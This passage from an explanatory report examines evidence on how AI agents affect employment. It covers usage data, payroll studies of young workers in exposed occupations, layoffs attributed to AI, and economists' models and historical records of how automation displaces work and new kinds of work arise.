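Codex's share of the text is much higher than its share of users because an agent writes far more than a chatbot, including commands and programs that the user may never read. Suppose nine people in an office each get 1,000 tokens from ChatGPT and one other person gets 20,000 from Codex. Codex then has 10 per cent of the users but produces 69 per cent of the text. The 99.8 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that agents do nearly all of OpenAI's work, and it leaves out work that staff do without AI.

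Agents are spreading from engineers to other staff, but at most companies this has only begun. Among workers whose job titles Johnston and colleagues could see, the average engineer outside OpenAI got 26.8 per cent of their AI text from Codex, and the average member of a legal team got 1.9 per cent. OpenAI reports that between August 2025 and June 2026, the number of non-developers using Codex rose 137-fold among personal accounts, 189-fold among employers' accounts and 12-fold inside the company. These multiples are large mostly because few non-developers used Codex in August 2025, when it was a programmers' tool. The personal accounts also include people who use it for hobbies or study, and OpenAI opened Codex to free users during the period.

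The change among OpenAI's own staff is more informative. The average engineer there got most of their AI text from Codex by December 2025, and lawyers, finance staff and recruiters reached the same point around April 2026. That four-month gap is much shorter than the year Shumer suggested. But OpenAI's staff have no limits on their use of AI, and the company ran training sessions to encourage it, so few other workplaces could move as quickly.

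People are also giving agents bigger tasks. The share of sampled personal users who made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1 per cent in December 2025 to 25.6 per cent by May 2026. An AI model estimated how long the tasks would take, and the figures count requests whether or not the agent succeeded. Working habits have changed less. In one week in June, about two-thirds of users with employers' accounts never ran two agents at once, while 28.6 per cent of OpenAI's staff ran at least five at once.

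Everyone who wrote the paper works for OpenAI or was its paid contractor, but evidence from elsewhere also shows a rapid move towards agents. Borri and colleagues used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models from different companies. They measured agent use by the share of tokens in responses that ended with a request to use a tool. That share rose from 8.5 per cent in September 2025 to 76.8 per cent a year later.

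Those figures also measure the amount of text, which exaggerates the change. In a sample of requests from June to October 2026, agent and coding tasks accounted for two-thirds of the tokens but only about a quarter of the requests, because each used five or six times as many tokens as other requests. OpenRouter handles about 2 per cent of the world's AI tokens, and its customers are probably more technical than most office workers.

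### Firms and workers in the United States

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of businesses whether they use AI. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 per cent said they did, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share has since reached 25.0 per cent, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which describes a tracker kept by Goldman Sachs economists. That is 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier. More than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms use AI, while growth in use has slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees.

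Comparisons with older figures are unreliable because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask about AI use in "producing goods or services" and now asks about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that uses AI only to write its advertisements now counts as a user, but it probably did not before.

A count of firms also gives a one-person business the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms employed 32 per cent of workers. Many of those workers may not use AI themselves.

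Surveys of workers give higher figures. According to Gallup, 16 per cent of American employees used AI at work daily in August 2026, 32 per cent at least a few times a week, and 53 per cent at least a few times a year. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives the figures for a year earlier as 10, 23 and 45 per cent. Daily use grew fastest proportionally, but almost half of employees still rarely or never use AI at work.

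None of these surveys separates agents from chatbots or shows how much work AI has taken over. Ruth's wholesaler would give the Census Bureau the same answer whether AI entered all its invoices or wrote one advertisement. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by Stanford economists, concludes that firms that have adopted AI mostly use it infrequently or in only one or two functions. The figures support Shumer's expectation that AI would spread to other office work, but are much weaker evidence that it is automating that work.

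### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in 2025 and extended in August 2026. It uses records from the payroll company ADP. The main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, using an earlier estimate of how much language models could help with each occupation's tasks.

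Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Employment in the other three groups grew by about 10 per cent. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 per cent.

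Total employment among young workers fell by only about 2 per cent, not 19, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline. The gap arose because employers hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Those already in these occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. Base pay hardly changed, although the records omit bonuses and shares.

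Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent in the two most exposed groups. If high interest rates or weak demand were the only problem in exposed occupations, older workers in those occupations should have suffered too, unless employers respond to such conditions mainly by hiring fewer beginners.

The pattern also extends beyond programming. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, their estimate of the fall in young people's employment hardly changes, and leaving out technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, and did not fall in the same way where people mainly use Claude as a helper. This distinction comes from Anthropic's usage records, so it reflects how one company's customers use AI.

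Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the reason is the kind of knowledge beginners have. Codified knowledge is taught from texts, which language models also learn from, while tacit knowledge comes from practice. A new accounts clerk may know the rules of bookkeeping from a course, but Ruth also knows which customers pay after a friendly call and which need a firm one. In the payroll data, young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge.

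The explanation is plausible, but the test is rough because it measures codified knowledge largely by how much formal education an occupation requires. When the economists control for the share of graduates in each occupation, the link with codified knowledge is no longer statistically significant, but the link between tacit knowledge and experienced workers' employment remains.

### How much of the gap AI explains

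Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. They give several reasons for caution, the most important of which is education. Among young workers, the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for the share of graduates reduces the gap to 9 points.

Which figure is better depends on why graduates are struggling, and the payroll data can't show why. If the pandemic damaged their education, the adjustment removes an effect unrelated to AI, and 9 is closer to the truth. If AI is good at exactly what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, and 18 is closer.

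Some of the movement also began before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young workers in exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on those in the least exposed occupations. They have since lost about 30 points. About 13 of those points reversed the earlier gain, which had disappeared by November 2022. The other 17 took them below where they stood in 2018 and 2019, so the end of the pandemic boom can't explain the whole fall.

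The timing of the decline makes it less likely that AI caused all of it. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), a February note by the same economists, adjusts for changes that affected each firm's whole workforce. After this adjustment, the decline becomes noticeable only in 2024. AI could do much more by then than in 2022, so it is a more likely cause of the later decline than of the earlier one. In the August revision, estimates of this kind depended more on how the economists set up the calculation.

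Between 2022 and 2024, the Census Bureau's large household survey shows young workers in the most exposed occupations only 2.2 points behind those in the least exposed, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The survey gap could be due to chance. But in professional, information and financial services the two sources give nearly the same gap, at 21.3 and 23.1 points. Most of the difference between them comes from education, health and public administration. The finding is therefore stronger for the office work that concerns Shumer than the overall comparison suggests, though the survey estimate has a wide margin of error.

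The payroll sample also contains few very small firms and none founded since it began, so if young people have moved to start-ups, the sample misses their new jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the revision, that no single study, including theirs, settles the question.

### Call centres

Customer service is the clearest case outside programming. Employment of young customer service workers has fallen substantially since ChatGPT's release, according to monthly payroll figures in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). SIEPR reports that employment of older workers in the same occupation stayed fairly stable or grew. Goldman's economists say AI is holding down employment in customer service, as well as in marketing, graphic design and some technology jobs.

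A study of a large call centre, which SIEPR summarises, suggests how this can happen even when AI only assists. An AI assistant raised the number of customer problems staff solved per hour by 15 per cent on average and by 30 per cent among beginners and weaker staff. The best staff did not get faster, and the quality of their answers fell slightly.

If a call centre gets the same number of calls as before and its beginners each solve 30 per cent more problems, it needs 23 per cent fewer of them (1 ÷ 1.3 = 0.77). But the tool also makes a beginner almost as useful as a more expensive colleague, which is a reason to hire more beginners and fewer experienced staff. Judging by the payroll figures, employers do not seem to have done this. One reason may be that newer systems answer simple enquiries on their own, and simple enquiries are what beginners used to learn on.

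### Agents and job advertisements

The payroll study measures exposure by occupation. Borri and colleagues infer each company's exposure from its share price, which lets them look for the effect of agents in particular. They estimate:

weekly return on its shares = a + b × (growth in agent use) + m × (return on the whole market) + other influences

The calculation uses the latest 26 weeks and measures growth in agent use from the OpenRouter records. The company's exposure is b. Suppose the market is flat, and one retailer's shares usually rise by half a per cent in weeks when agent use jumps, while another's don't move. The first retailer has the higher exposure, because investors seem to expect agents to help it more.

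Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025. Borri and colleagues measured each company's exposure as it stood just before that date and found that, over the next six months, job advertisements grew 4.73 per cent less at companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. When they also allowed for exposure to AI in general, the difference was 4.15 per cent, or about 82 fewer advertisements out of 2,006 at the average company.

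The effect fell mainly on non-senior jobs and on advertisements that didn't ask for skill with AI tools. Advertised wages did not fall. The payroll study, which used different data, also found fewer openings for junior workers, little change for senior ones and little movement in pay.

The method's main weakness is that it compares companies, so it can't show how many jobs agents have eliminated. If every company had cut its job advertisements by 5 per cent, the comparison would show no effect, and if jobs had simply moved from more exposed companies to less exposed ones, it would show a large one. Advertisements are also an imperfect measure of hiring, since one advertisement can fill several posts or none.

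Exposure is also a noisy measure. Taken alone, it accounts for less than 1 per cent of the differences between companies in how their advertisements changed. Companies with higher exposure later mentioned AI agents more often in their official reports, which suggests that the measure has some validity, but managers can mention agents without using them. The estimate also measures the effect of Claude Code 2.0 only if exposed companies would otherwise have advertised at the same pace as the rest. The two groups followed similar trends before the release, but something else may have affected the exposed companies that autumn.

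The economists also tried an occupational exposure score like the payroll study's, but it predicted little about how companies' job advertisements changed. The two studies' findings are therefore more consistent on which workers are affected than on which employers are cutting back.

### Studies that find little effect

Several studies have found no effect of AI on total employment. SIEPR reports that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of American workers most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 among the least exposed fifth. The Budget Lab at Yale finds little relation between exposure and total employment. In Census Bureau data, only 5 per cent of firms say that AI has changed the number of people they employ, and as many report gains as losses. Four in five executives surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta said AI had not yet changed their headcount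 or improved productivity.

These results are compatible with the payroll study, because young workers in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 per cent of the jobs in the payroll sample in November 2022, and about 57 per cent of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups. A 19 per cent shortfall in those exposed jobs amounts to less than 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample. A change that small could easily go undetected in national figures.

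Research from Denmark is harder to explain if AI is the cause. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same weakness among young workers there, but it was no greater at firms that encouraged staff to use AI than at firms that didn't. If AI were the cause, the firms using it most should have cut back most. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger did find this in the US, where junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with those that hadn't. Countries may differ, and the two studies also define adoption differently, since encouraging staff to try a chatbot is a smaller step than reorganising work around AI.

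Remote work is another possible explanation for the decline in junior hiring in jobs exposed to AI, because beginners learn less from colleagues they rarely meet. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work can account for the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll records, and exposure to AI still predicted a decline. The disagreement may come from the different data.

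According to SIEPR, firms that began paying for AI increased their employment by 10 per cent over the next two years, and those that spent the most per employee drove the increase. This is weak evidence that AI created the jobs, because successful firms have more money to spend on AI and more reason to hire.

### Layoffs blamed on AI

Layoff counts get more attention than any of this research, but they are the least reliable evidence. Goldman's economists counted 208,000 job cuts that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Using their own model, they estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June 2026.

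The count can be too low or too high. Lichtenberg points out that it includes only announced layoffs for which the company named AI as the reason. It leaves out jobs lost when employers stop hiring or don't replace people who leave, which the payroll study suggests is most of the effect. But it includes cuts that companies blame on AI and would have made anyway. It also leaves out new jobs, which take longer to show up in official records.

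Company announcements seem to be a poor guide to how far automation has spread, because the monthly figures vary so much. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counted a record 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, about 40 per cent of all cuts announced that month, but only 1,265 in October. The fall does not mean that AI became worse at office work. A few large employers can account for most of a month's total, so it depends heavily on when they announce cuts and what reason they give.

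Companies have reason to blame AI for layoffs, because that sounds better to investors than admitting they hired too many people. SIEPR's review concludes that some cuts reflect automation, while others free up cash to invest in AI or reverse hiring from the pandemic. It cites a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks technology companies are "AI-washing" their layoffs. Altman would rather people didn't blame AI for job losses, but many labour economists share his doubts. Human resources executives say they see AI's effect more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs.

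A layoff shows that automation has spread only if AI now does the work, not if the employer cut the job to pay for AI. Andy Challenger, of the same firm, said in April that money for some jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the workers.

In August, Goldman described AI's effects on jobs as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. By late October, the bank said in a memo that they had become visible in finance, telecommunications and administrative services (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). It also found that displaced workers aged 35 and over are hit hardest (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). This is consistent with the payroll study. Experienced people in exposed occupations may be no more likely than before to lose their jobs, but those who do can still find it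 harder than younger people to get another.

### What a recession could change

*The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the wave of AI layoffs many people predicted did not happen, and that Goldman expects a "low-hire, low-fire" market for another year. So far, the evidence is against the mass unemployment Amodei forecast, but it fits the first stage he described, a slowdown in hiring, which has reached customer service as well as programming.

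A calm labour market may be a poor guide to automation's later effects on jobs. Joseph Briggs, a Goldman economist, finds that companies have historically saved layoffs from automation for downturns (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). An employer who could manage with seven clerks may keep ten while business is good and cut three when sales fall. If Briggs is right, jobs that employers no longer need can accumulate without showing up in unemployment figures or layoff counts.

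The United States lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. One month's figure is weak evidence of a downturn, and it doesn't show that AI caused the loss. But if a recession follows, it will test whether employers have kept office workers because they need them or because they have not yet had a reason to let them go.

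## How new kinds of work arise

If a recession leads employers to cut office staff they no longer need, those workers' prospects will depend on how much new work appears. Nadella expects new work to appear because it always has. Economists have studied why it appeared in the past, how much there was and who got it, and their findings only partly support his view.

### The race between automation and new tasks

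In *The Race between Man and Machine*, the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) arrange all the tasks in an economy along a line from N − 1 to N. People's advantage over machines increases along the line. Typing an invoice would be near the start and settling a dispute with a supplier near the end. Machines do every task up to a point called I, and people do the rest.

In the simplest case, every task receives an equal share of spending. Labour's share of income, meaning the part of all income that workers receive as pay, is then the length of the stretch that people do:

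labour's share = N − I

Suppose N is 1 and machines do the tasks up to 0.40. The table shows what happens when automation advances by 0.05 and new tasks then add 0.05.

| | Tasks run from | Machines do tasks up to | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| After automation advances | 0 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| After new tasks appear | 0.05 to 1.05 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

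The line keeps the same length because new tasks replace the oldest ones. If suppliers stop sending paper invoices, for example, nobody needs a machine to read them. The displacement effect causes the fall from 0.60 to 0.55, and the reinstatement effect causes the return to 0.60.

A smaller share doesn't have to mean lower pay, because automation also raises output. If output starts at 100, workers receive 60. Once their share has fallen to 0.55, they receive 60 again only if output reaches 109. In this simple case, before companies have had time to build more machines, the gain is roughly:

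growth in output ≈ 0.05 × ln(cost of a person doing the task ÷ cost of a machine doing it)

If machines do the newly automated tasks at half the cost, output rises by about 3.5 per cent and workers' total pay falls from 60 to 57. At a tenth of the cost, output rises by about 12 per cent and total pay rises to nearly 62. Workers therefore lose most when machines are only slightly cheaper than workers, because the machines then take over tasks but add little to output.

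### Why companies create tasks for people

In the model, automation also gives companies a reason to create new tasks. It raises productivity more than wages, so labour becomes cheaper relative to what it produces. Automating the next task then saves less money, and a new product or service that relies on people becomes more profitable. If AI left many accounts clerks looking for work, for instance, a company might start sending someone to small shops every month to go through their books, a service that used to cost too much to offer. Companies can then keep automating old tasks and creating new ones, while labour's share of income stays stable in the long run.

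In a research brief on their model, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) say there is no guarantee that the corrective force is strong enough to maintain this balance. If machines become cheap enough relative to wages, they end up doing everything in the model. When the model includes workers with different skills, inequality rises during the adjustment, whether faster automation or a burst of new tasks causes it.

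Another assumption of the model is that people are better than machines at each new task when it first appears. Shumer's claim that AI leaves workers no gap to move into contradicts this assumption.

### Displacement and reinstatement since 1947

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, estimated how much automation had displaced workers from tasks in the United States and how much new tasks had reinstated them. They could not observe tasks directly, so they started from the share of each industry's income that went to workers. They removed changes caused by wages and the price of machines, and treated the rest as a change in the tasks people did. If this remaining change was negative over a five-year period, they counted it as displacement, and if it was positive, as reinstatement. The table shows the average effects on demand for labour across the economy, in per cent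 a year.

| Period | Displacement | Reinstatement | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | −0.48 | +0.47 | −0.01 |
| 1987–2017 | −0.70 | +0.35 | −0.35 |

In the 40 years to 1987, new tasks made up for almost all the work that machines took over. After that, machines took over work faster, especially in manufacturing, and new tasks appeared more slowly. A shortfall of 0.35 per cent a year leaves demand for labour about 10 per cent lower after 30 years than if new tasks had kept pace. Productivity also grew more slowly, so it did less to offset the loss.

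The method is indirect. If an industry automated some tasks and created others in the same five years, the method captures only the difference, so the true rates of both were probably higher. A fall in workers' share for some other reason, such as dominant companies keeping more of their income as profit, could also be mistaken for displacement. Still, the estimates fit Nadella's view well until 1987 and poorly afterwards, and the later period came before AI could do much office work.

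### Counting new job titles

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, looked for new work in the US Census Bureau's index of more than 30,000 job titles. People describe their jobs to the bureau in their own words, and its staff classify each answer by looking it up in the index. When an unfamiliar title keeps turning up, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The economists compared each edition of the index with the one before and discarded titles that only reworded existing ones, such as "software applications developer" when the index already contained "software developer".

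Titles often enter the index long after the work begins. Orville and Wilbur Wright gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and aeroplane inventor in 1910, but the index did not include "airplane designer" until 1950. The index added "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. Some new titles describe old activities that had become common specialities, such as "fingernail technician", added in 2000.

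Autor and his co-authors estimate that about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in job titles that did not exist in 1940, including 74 per cent of professionals and 46 per cent of production workers. The 60 per cent figure is probably the most quoted evidence for the view that new work replaces old, but it is an estimate because the Census Bureau does not record how many people hold each title.

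The economists used a method that Jeffrey Lin introduced in 2011. If 10 of the 200 titles within an occupation are new, the method counts 5 per cent of its workers as holding new titles. This can be wrong because a new title may have a few hundred holders while an old one has a million.

In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption by reading people's own descriptions of their jobs in confidential census surveys from 2011 to 2023. They found that 18.3 per cent of workers held titles introduced since 1970, whereas Lin's method gives about one in three. Part of the gap arises because they required a closer match before counting a job as new. Lin's method should also work better for older titles, which have had longer to attract workers. If it overstated the 60 per cent figure in the same proportion, the true share would be about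 a third, which is still a lot of new work but not most jobs.

How fast new work appears is even harder to establish. Esposito and Zhang report that Lin estimated that 8.2 per cent of workers in 1990 had job titles added in the previous decade, and 4.4 per cent in 2000. The data behind *New Frontiers* give 3.8 per cent for 1990 and 11.4 per cent for 2000, which suggests that new work sped up in the 1990s rather than slowed. The two sources used different lists of titles, and the Census Bureau barely updated its index in 1990. These figures can't settle whether the spread of personal computers brought new work faster than before.

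### Which inventions lead to new work

To find out where new job titles come from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers do, and as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produces. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine counted as automation for mail handlers, and a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counted as augmentation for nail technicians. Augmentation in this sense includes inventions that give an occupation something new to sell, as well as tools that help someone with a task.

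The table shows how much faster new titles appeared over a decade in occupations with 10 per cent more patents of each type. Each estimate holds the other type constant and compares similar occupations.

| Period | 10% more augmentation patents | 10% more automation patents |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| 1980–2018 | 1.4% | −0.5% |
| Whole period | 2.1% | 0.2% |

All the augmentation estimates are statistically significant, but none of the automation estimates is significant at the usual 5 per cent level, even though the same occupations tend to attract both types of patent. Employment and total pay also grew in occupations with more augmentation patents and shrank in those with more automation patents. To check whether inventions caused these changes, the economists used major breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict patents, and got similar results.

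Demand also affects how quickly new job titles appear. They appeared more slowly in occupations that lost business to Chinese imports, and faster in those where changes in the age of the population increased demand. Demand helps explain the growth of new work in personal services, where few inventions have helped workers.

These results count against the simplest argument for new work, that automation has always created it. In this record, an occupation gained new titles when inventions improved or extended what it could offer, and automating its existing tasks did little to add them. But a comparison between occupations can miss new work that automation creates indirectly. If automation makes goods cheaper and people spend the savings on drama therapy, the new titles appear in a different occupation from the one that was automated.

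AI could have either effect. The agent that enters Ruth's invoices resembles the mail-processing machine. An agent that predicts which goods each customer will run out of next week might let the wholesaler sell a new advisory service, which might create a job advising customers. However, the link between augmentation patents and new job titles was only about half as strong after 1980 as before, while the job losses associated with automation patents grew.

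### Who gets the new jobs

The 60 per cent figure does not show that workers displaced by machines got the new jobs. Almost nobody working in 2018 had been working in 1940. Employment also grew substantially in between, so young people and immigrants could have filled the new kinds of jobs while displaced workers took worse jobs in old occupations or stopped working.

In their later paper, Autor and colleagues could link the 1940 and 1950 census records of about 35 per cent of workers. Only 7.2 per cent of those who held long-established titles in 1940 were in new work in 1950, compared with 19.0 per cent of those already in new work in 1940, some of whom had moved to a newer title. These figures cover all workers, not only those who lost jobs to machines, but they suggest that moving from old work to new was uncommon even in a decade of rapid growth.

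New work goes disproportionately to younger and more educated people. Workers under 30 are the most likely to hold new job titles, and those aged 55 to 64 are the least likely. From 2011 to 2023, people with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to be in new work than people with only a high school diploma, even after the economists allowed for occupation, industry and place.

The type of new work available to people without degrees has changed too. In 1950, production and clerical jobs made up more than 40 per cent of new work among those with less than four years of college. They now make up less than 25 per cent, and health and personal services, which typically pay less, have overtaken them. Between 1940 and 1980, a clerk whose job disappeared might have found a new kind of clerical job, but new clerical work has been much scarcer since then.

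This evidence is mixed for the young people whom employers are now hiring less often in exposed occupations. Being young or educated has made people more likely to get new work in the past. But new work usually requires expertise, which people often acquire in the junior jobs that are now harder to get.

### New work and more of the same work

Autor and his co-authors argue that expertise distinguishes a new kind of work from more of an existing kind, such as a second accounts clerk's job. A new speciality needs knowledge that few people have yet, so employers have to pay extra for it.

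Between 2011 and 2023, people in new work earned about 17 per cent more than other workers, mostly because new titles are concentrated in well-paid occupations. When the economists compared people with similar backgrounds in the same occupation, industry and county, the gap shrank to 1.8 per cent. The gap was larger for titles linked to technology, such as database administrator, than for others, such as conference planner. It was also larger for newer titles, as the table shows.

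| Period in which the title appeared | Extra pay, linked to technology | Extra pay, other new work |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | 9.6% | 3.1% |
| 1980–2000 | 4.0% | 0.9% |
| 1970–1980 | about 0 | −1.3% |

The pattern fits the idea that the extra pay for new work fades as more people learn the skills. The decline appears both in titles linked to technology and in the rest, which makes it less likely that the newest titles are just better paid by nature. People who choose new work may also be unusually able, but in the linked censuses, those who were in new work in 1940 earned more in 1950 than similar workers, even after allowing for their earlier earnings. This suggests that they learned something valuable.

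Only about a third of people in new kinds of work hold titles linked to technology. Many of the rest work in jobs that reflect changing tastes, incomes and needs, such as mental health aide. If new work in the age of AI follows the same pattern, counting jobs with "AI" in the title would miss most of it.

Government spending can also create new work. During the Second World War, the US government paid for large factories in some counties and not others. By 1950, the share of workers in new job titles was 0.35 percentage points higher in counties that got a factory than in similar counties that didn't, though the two groups had not differed in 1940. The effect is small compared with the national share of 7.2 per cent, and almost all of it was in jobs linked to technology. At least some of the benefit went to existing residents, because people living in the factory counties in 1940 were more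 likely than similar people elsewhere to move into new work.

### Job losses appear first

Even if new work eventually makes up for lost work, it may arrive too late for the people who lost it. Esposito and Zhang studied this delay in a November 2026 paper. Their employer, micro1, has a commercial interest in the idea that AI creates work, and their paper counts micro1's own business, training AI, among the new activities that official figures miss. But their historical figures come from public census data, so others can check them.

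Between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms cut about a million more jobs a year than they added. By 1998, 42.4 per cent of payroll jobs were at firms that had first hired staff in 1978 or later. After five years, each year's new firms together still had about 80 per cent of their initial jobs.

This does not show that computers created the jobs. Firms open and close in every period, and Esposito and Zhang accept that the totals alone can't identify an effect of technology. A job at a new firm also isn't necessarily a new kind of work, since start-ups need bookkeepers too.

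To estimate the effect of technology more directly, they compared 84 industries that differed in their exposure to the automation patents of the 1980s. The table shows how much employment differed in an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average, as a percentage of its jobs in 1978. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Year | Firms operating before 1977 | Firms that started later |
|---|---|---|
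| 1982 | −4.95 (1.84) | +0.82 (1.28) |
| 1998 | −9.39 (6.57) | +5.94 (7.17) |

Existing firms clearly lost jobs early on. New firms seem to have made up for about 63 per cent of the loss by 1998, but the standard errors are so large that the true figure could be anywhere from zero to more than 100 per cent. The evidence for the early losses is therefore much stronger than the evidence that new jobs later replaced them.

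New jobs come later than job cuts. A software company that already has customers can use AI to answer their questions as soon as the system works well enough, and then needs fewer support staff. Someone who uses AI to build a new product still has to find out whether anyone wants it, make it reliable and win customers before hiring anyone. Existing companies also need time to sell more after their costs fall.

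Esposito and Zhang modelled this process, assuming that AI becomes 50 per cent more efficient and that starting a project takes less effort. If the efficiency gain arrives all at once, the hours that employers pay for fall by 4.6 per cent and take about three years to recover. If it spreads over seven years, which they consider closer to the actual pace, hours fall by at most 0.23 per cent and recover after about seven years.

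The recovery in hours depends partly on an assumption about how much leisure people choose. In the main version, hours are 0.32 per cent above their starting level after 15 years. If people take more of their higher income as leisure, hours are still about half a per cent below it after 15 years, although people consume more. The model also leaves out differences between workers, so a full recovery in total hours could hide heavy losses among clerks.

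### New work that payrolls miss

Official figures can make the delay look longer than it is, because payroll figures exclude founders who work for themselves and most contractors. In 2024 the number of American businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs. Most of these businesses are part-time, and nobody knows how much of the rise is due to AI. But if new work reaches payrolls one to three years late, the worst fall in hours in the seven-year case would appear to be 0.6 to 1.0 per cent instead of 0.23 per cent.

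Esposito and Zhang propose a direct measure, which divides the hours people are paid for in new activities by the hours that automation has displaced. A ratio above one means new work more than replaces the old. For 1990 to 2018, they get a ratio of 1.09 if they count an occupation as losing jobs whenever it grew more slowly than total employment, and 2.92 if they count only occupations that actually shrank.

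Neither figure isolates the effect of automation, because occupations lose jobs for many other reasons. Both also depend on Lin's method for estimating how many people hold new titles. If that method overstates new work as much here as it did in the later survey data, the 1.09 figure falls to about 0.6, and new work no longer makes up for the losses. The measure is a good idea, but the data needed to calculate it reliably do not yet exist.

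Evidence from the AI period shows the start of the process Esposito and Zhang describe. They cite two 2026 studies in which new firm formation rose by 10 to 20 per cent in the industries where AI can help founders most. Up to the first quarter of 2026, though, industries more exposed to language models had neither created more jobs at new workplaces nor lost significantly more at existing ones. Esposito and Zhang say their model predicts this result, but that the figures would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls. If new work reaches payrolls one to three years late, measured hours in the seven-year case would take between 7.7 and 11.7 years to recover. If the process began with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, payroll figures might not show a full recovery until some time between 2030 and 2034.

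## What happened to jobs that were automated before

Nobody will know until the 2030s whether new work has made up for the office tasks that AI takes over, but the effects of power looms, dial telephones, cash machines and spreadsheets are already clear. Some of the occupations they changed disappeared, while others grew for decades. Much of the difference came from how much more people bought when prices fell.

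### Why some automated industries hired more people

Economists measure this response by the demand elasticity. Suppose a new machine doubles what each worker produces, and competition forces companies to halve the price. If the elasticity is e, customers buy 2^e times as much. Each unit takes half the labour, so employment changes by a factor of:

2^e ÷ 2 = 2^(e − 1)

| Elasticity | Purchases multiply by | Employment multiplies by |
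|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

When productivity doubles, an industry with 100 workers ends up with 71 if the price elasticity of demand is 0.5 and 141 if it is 1.5. These figures assume that labour is the whole cost of the product. If labour is only half the cost, doubling productivity cuts the price by a quarter, and the elasticity has to exceed 2.4 for employment to grow.

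The elasticity of demand changes as a product gets cheaper, according to Bessen (2019) in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*. People value some uses of cloth more than others. They will pay a high price for a first set of clothes, but will buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. Suppose customers have uses for 100 yards of cloth, with values spread evenly from $0 to $100 a yard. Weavers earn $10 an hour, and labour is the only cost.

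| Hours to make a yard | Price of a yard | Yards sold | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $80 | 20 | 160 |
| 5 | $50 | 50 | 250 |
| 2 | $20 | 80 | 160 |
| 1 | $10 | 90 | 90 |

At first, each cut in the price of cloth leads to so many new uses that the total work of making it grows. Once customers have most of the cloth they want, better machines only reduce the work. Bessen estimated how the price elasticity of demand changed in three American industries.

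| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

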